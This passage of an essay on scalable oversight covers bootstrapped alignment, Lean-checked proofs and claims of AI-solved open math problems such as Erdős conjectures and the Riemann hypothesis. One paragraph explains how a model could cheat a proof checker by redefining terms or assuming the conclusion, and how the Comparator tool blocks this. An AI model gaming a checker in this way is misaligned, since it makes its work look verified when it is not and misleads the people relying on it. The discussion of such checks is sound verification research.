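- having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions.

The first of these comes closest to testing easy-to-hard generalization. It could rule out proxies that fail, but a proxy that passes will have been tested only on questions that people managed to answer.

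### The case for gradual bootstrapping

To avoid one large jump, Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith have all proposed plans in which each generation of AI agents helps to align and assess the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous generation may be able to do the research needed to align it. Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance, so people could supervise the early stages. In 2025, Carlsmith suggested automating experimental research first, because its results are easier to check, and then using it to help with more conceptual work.

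This is a good reply if somebody can detect the important errors at each stage, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that neither the people nor the agents detect. Suppose the first generation trusts one kind of honesty test too much. It may approve a second generation with the same fault, which then assesses the third. Smaller steps wouldn't remove this error, because every step shares it.

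Small steps let developers test their forecasts. Suppose better AI assistance lets the laboratory label tier 8 in the example above. The two curves are almost five points apart there, so 600 new labels would probably be enough to favor one of them. A laboratory that has correctly forecast accuracy on several new tiers has a better reason to trust its next forecast than one that jumps straight from tier 6 to tier 12. But the new labels must not depend on the model being tested, or its mistakes could make the forecast look correct.

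### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software can confirm an answer that nobody knew before. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its central program, the kernel, checks each step against a small set of logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. The person running it doesn't need to understand the proof.

Work on open problems is hard to grade automatically without formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier benchmarks relied on problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph, that is hard to find but easy to test. Most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. The programs that test the objects can also be unreliable, and one benchmark's developers removed two problems in July 2026 for this reason.

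Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people must check that the statement matches the intended problem. A model could also cheat by redefining a term to make the statement trivially true, or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against such cheating with a program called Comparator, which compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, and rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard ones.

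A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that an accompanying article is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI released Lean code and an article with a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that one lemma in the article claims a stronger inequality than the cited code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the article. People who want to learn from a model's work will mostly read its explanation, which Lean didn't check in this case.

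### What AI systems have solved

Claims about open problems need checking even when the mathematics is correct. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the problem list, didn't know about.

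Later systems have produced new proofs, but it is often unclear how many problems they failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

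Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, ran a test that does report the failures. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered important and difficult, all open as of August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a Lean proof or disproof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and the compute for all attempts cost over $220,000.

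These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. An earlier AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

The number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 of the 68 by October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on October 6. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. These numbers don't give a success rate, because a family isn't the same as a problem and OpenAI published only results it considered significant, as International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming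 Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Lean proofs accompanied many of the manuscripts, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Experts cannot easily check the manuscripts instead. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

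The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. But there is no readable version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts to write one ran to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge didn't share.

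Other claims have much less support. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to determine whether a theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The company hasn't released the 1,147-page proof, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before publishing it.

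### How far these results count

The verified proofs show that a model can reach correct answers that no person could have supplied as labels. This matters for the elicitation account, because training can elicit knowledge beyond what people have only if the model already contains it.

However, these results don't show that easy labels are enough to elicit such knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't restrict these models' training to easy problems. A developer can also use Lean to reward correct proofs at any difficulty, including proofs of statements that no person has proved. Success in mathematics may therefore show how much a model can learn from a good checker, but little about transfer from easy labels. Alpöge also guided the Riemann proof by choosing the approach and working with Claude through repeated attempts.

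The checker also makes failures visible. In Epoch AI's main test, Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures, and each failed attempt ended without a verified proof. If Astra had written 68 ordinary arguments instead, the researchers would have had to work out which ones were right.

An earlier test, First Proof, used research problems whose contributors had solved them but not published the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later said that at least five were probably correct, but experts had found a mistake in one it had been confident about. In the second round, the organizers tested four AI systems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the systems' 39 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at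 least one passing grade. This is impressive for research mathematics, but a laboratory without referees wouldn't have known which proofs to trust.

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that substitutes such as reward models and language-model judges become more vulnerable to shared errors as they rely less on independent evidence. The problem is worst on questions like the laboratory's, which even experts can't settle.

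Formal proofs could still support a more direct experiment. Researchers could train a model only on easy mathematics with reliable labels, ask it whether each of Epoch AI's conjectures is true, and use Lean proofs only to grade its answers. The base model's knowledge cutoff would have to predate the solutions. With just 17 solved conjectures, a score near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the test would need many more formally verified results, such as those in OpenAI's October release. Those results would also be a biased sample, because they include only problems that somebody, usually an AI system, has solved.
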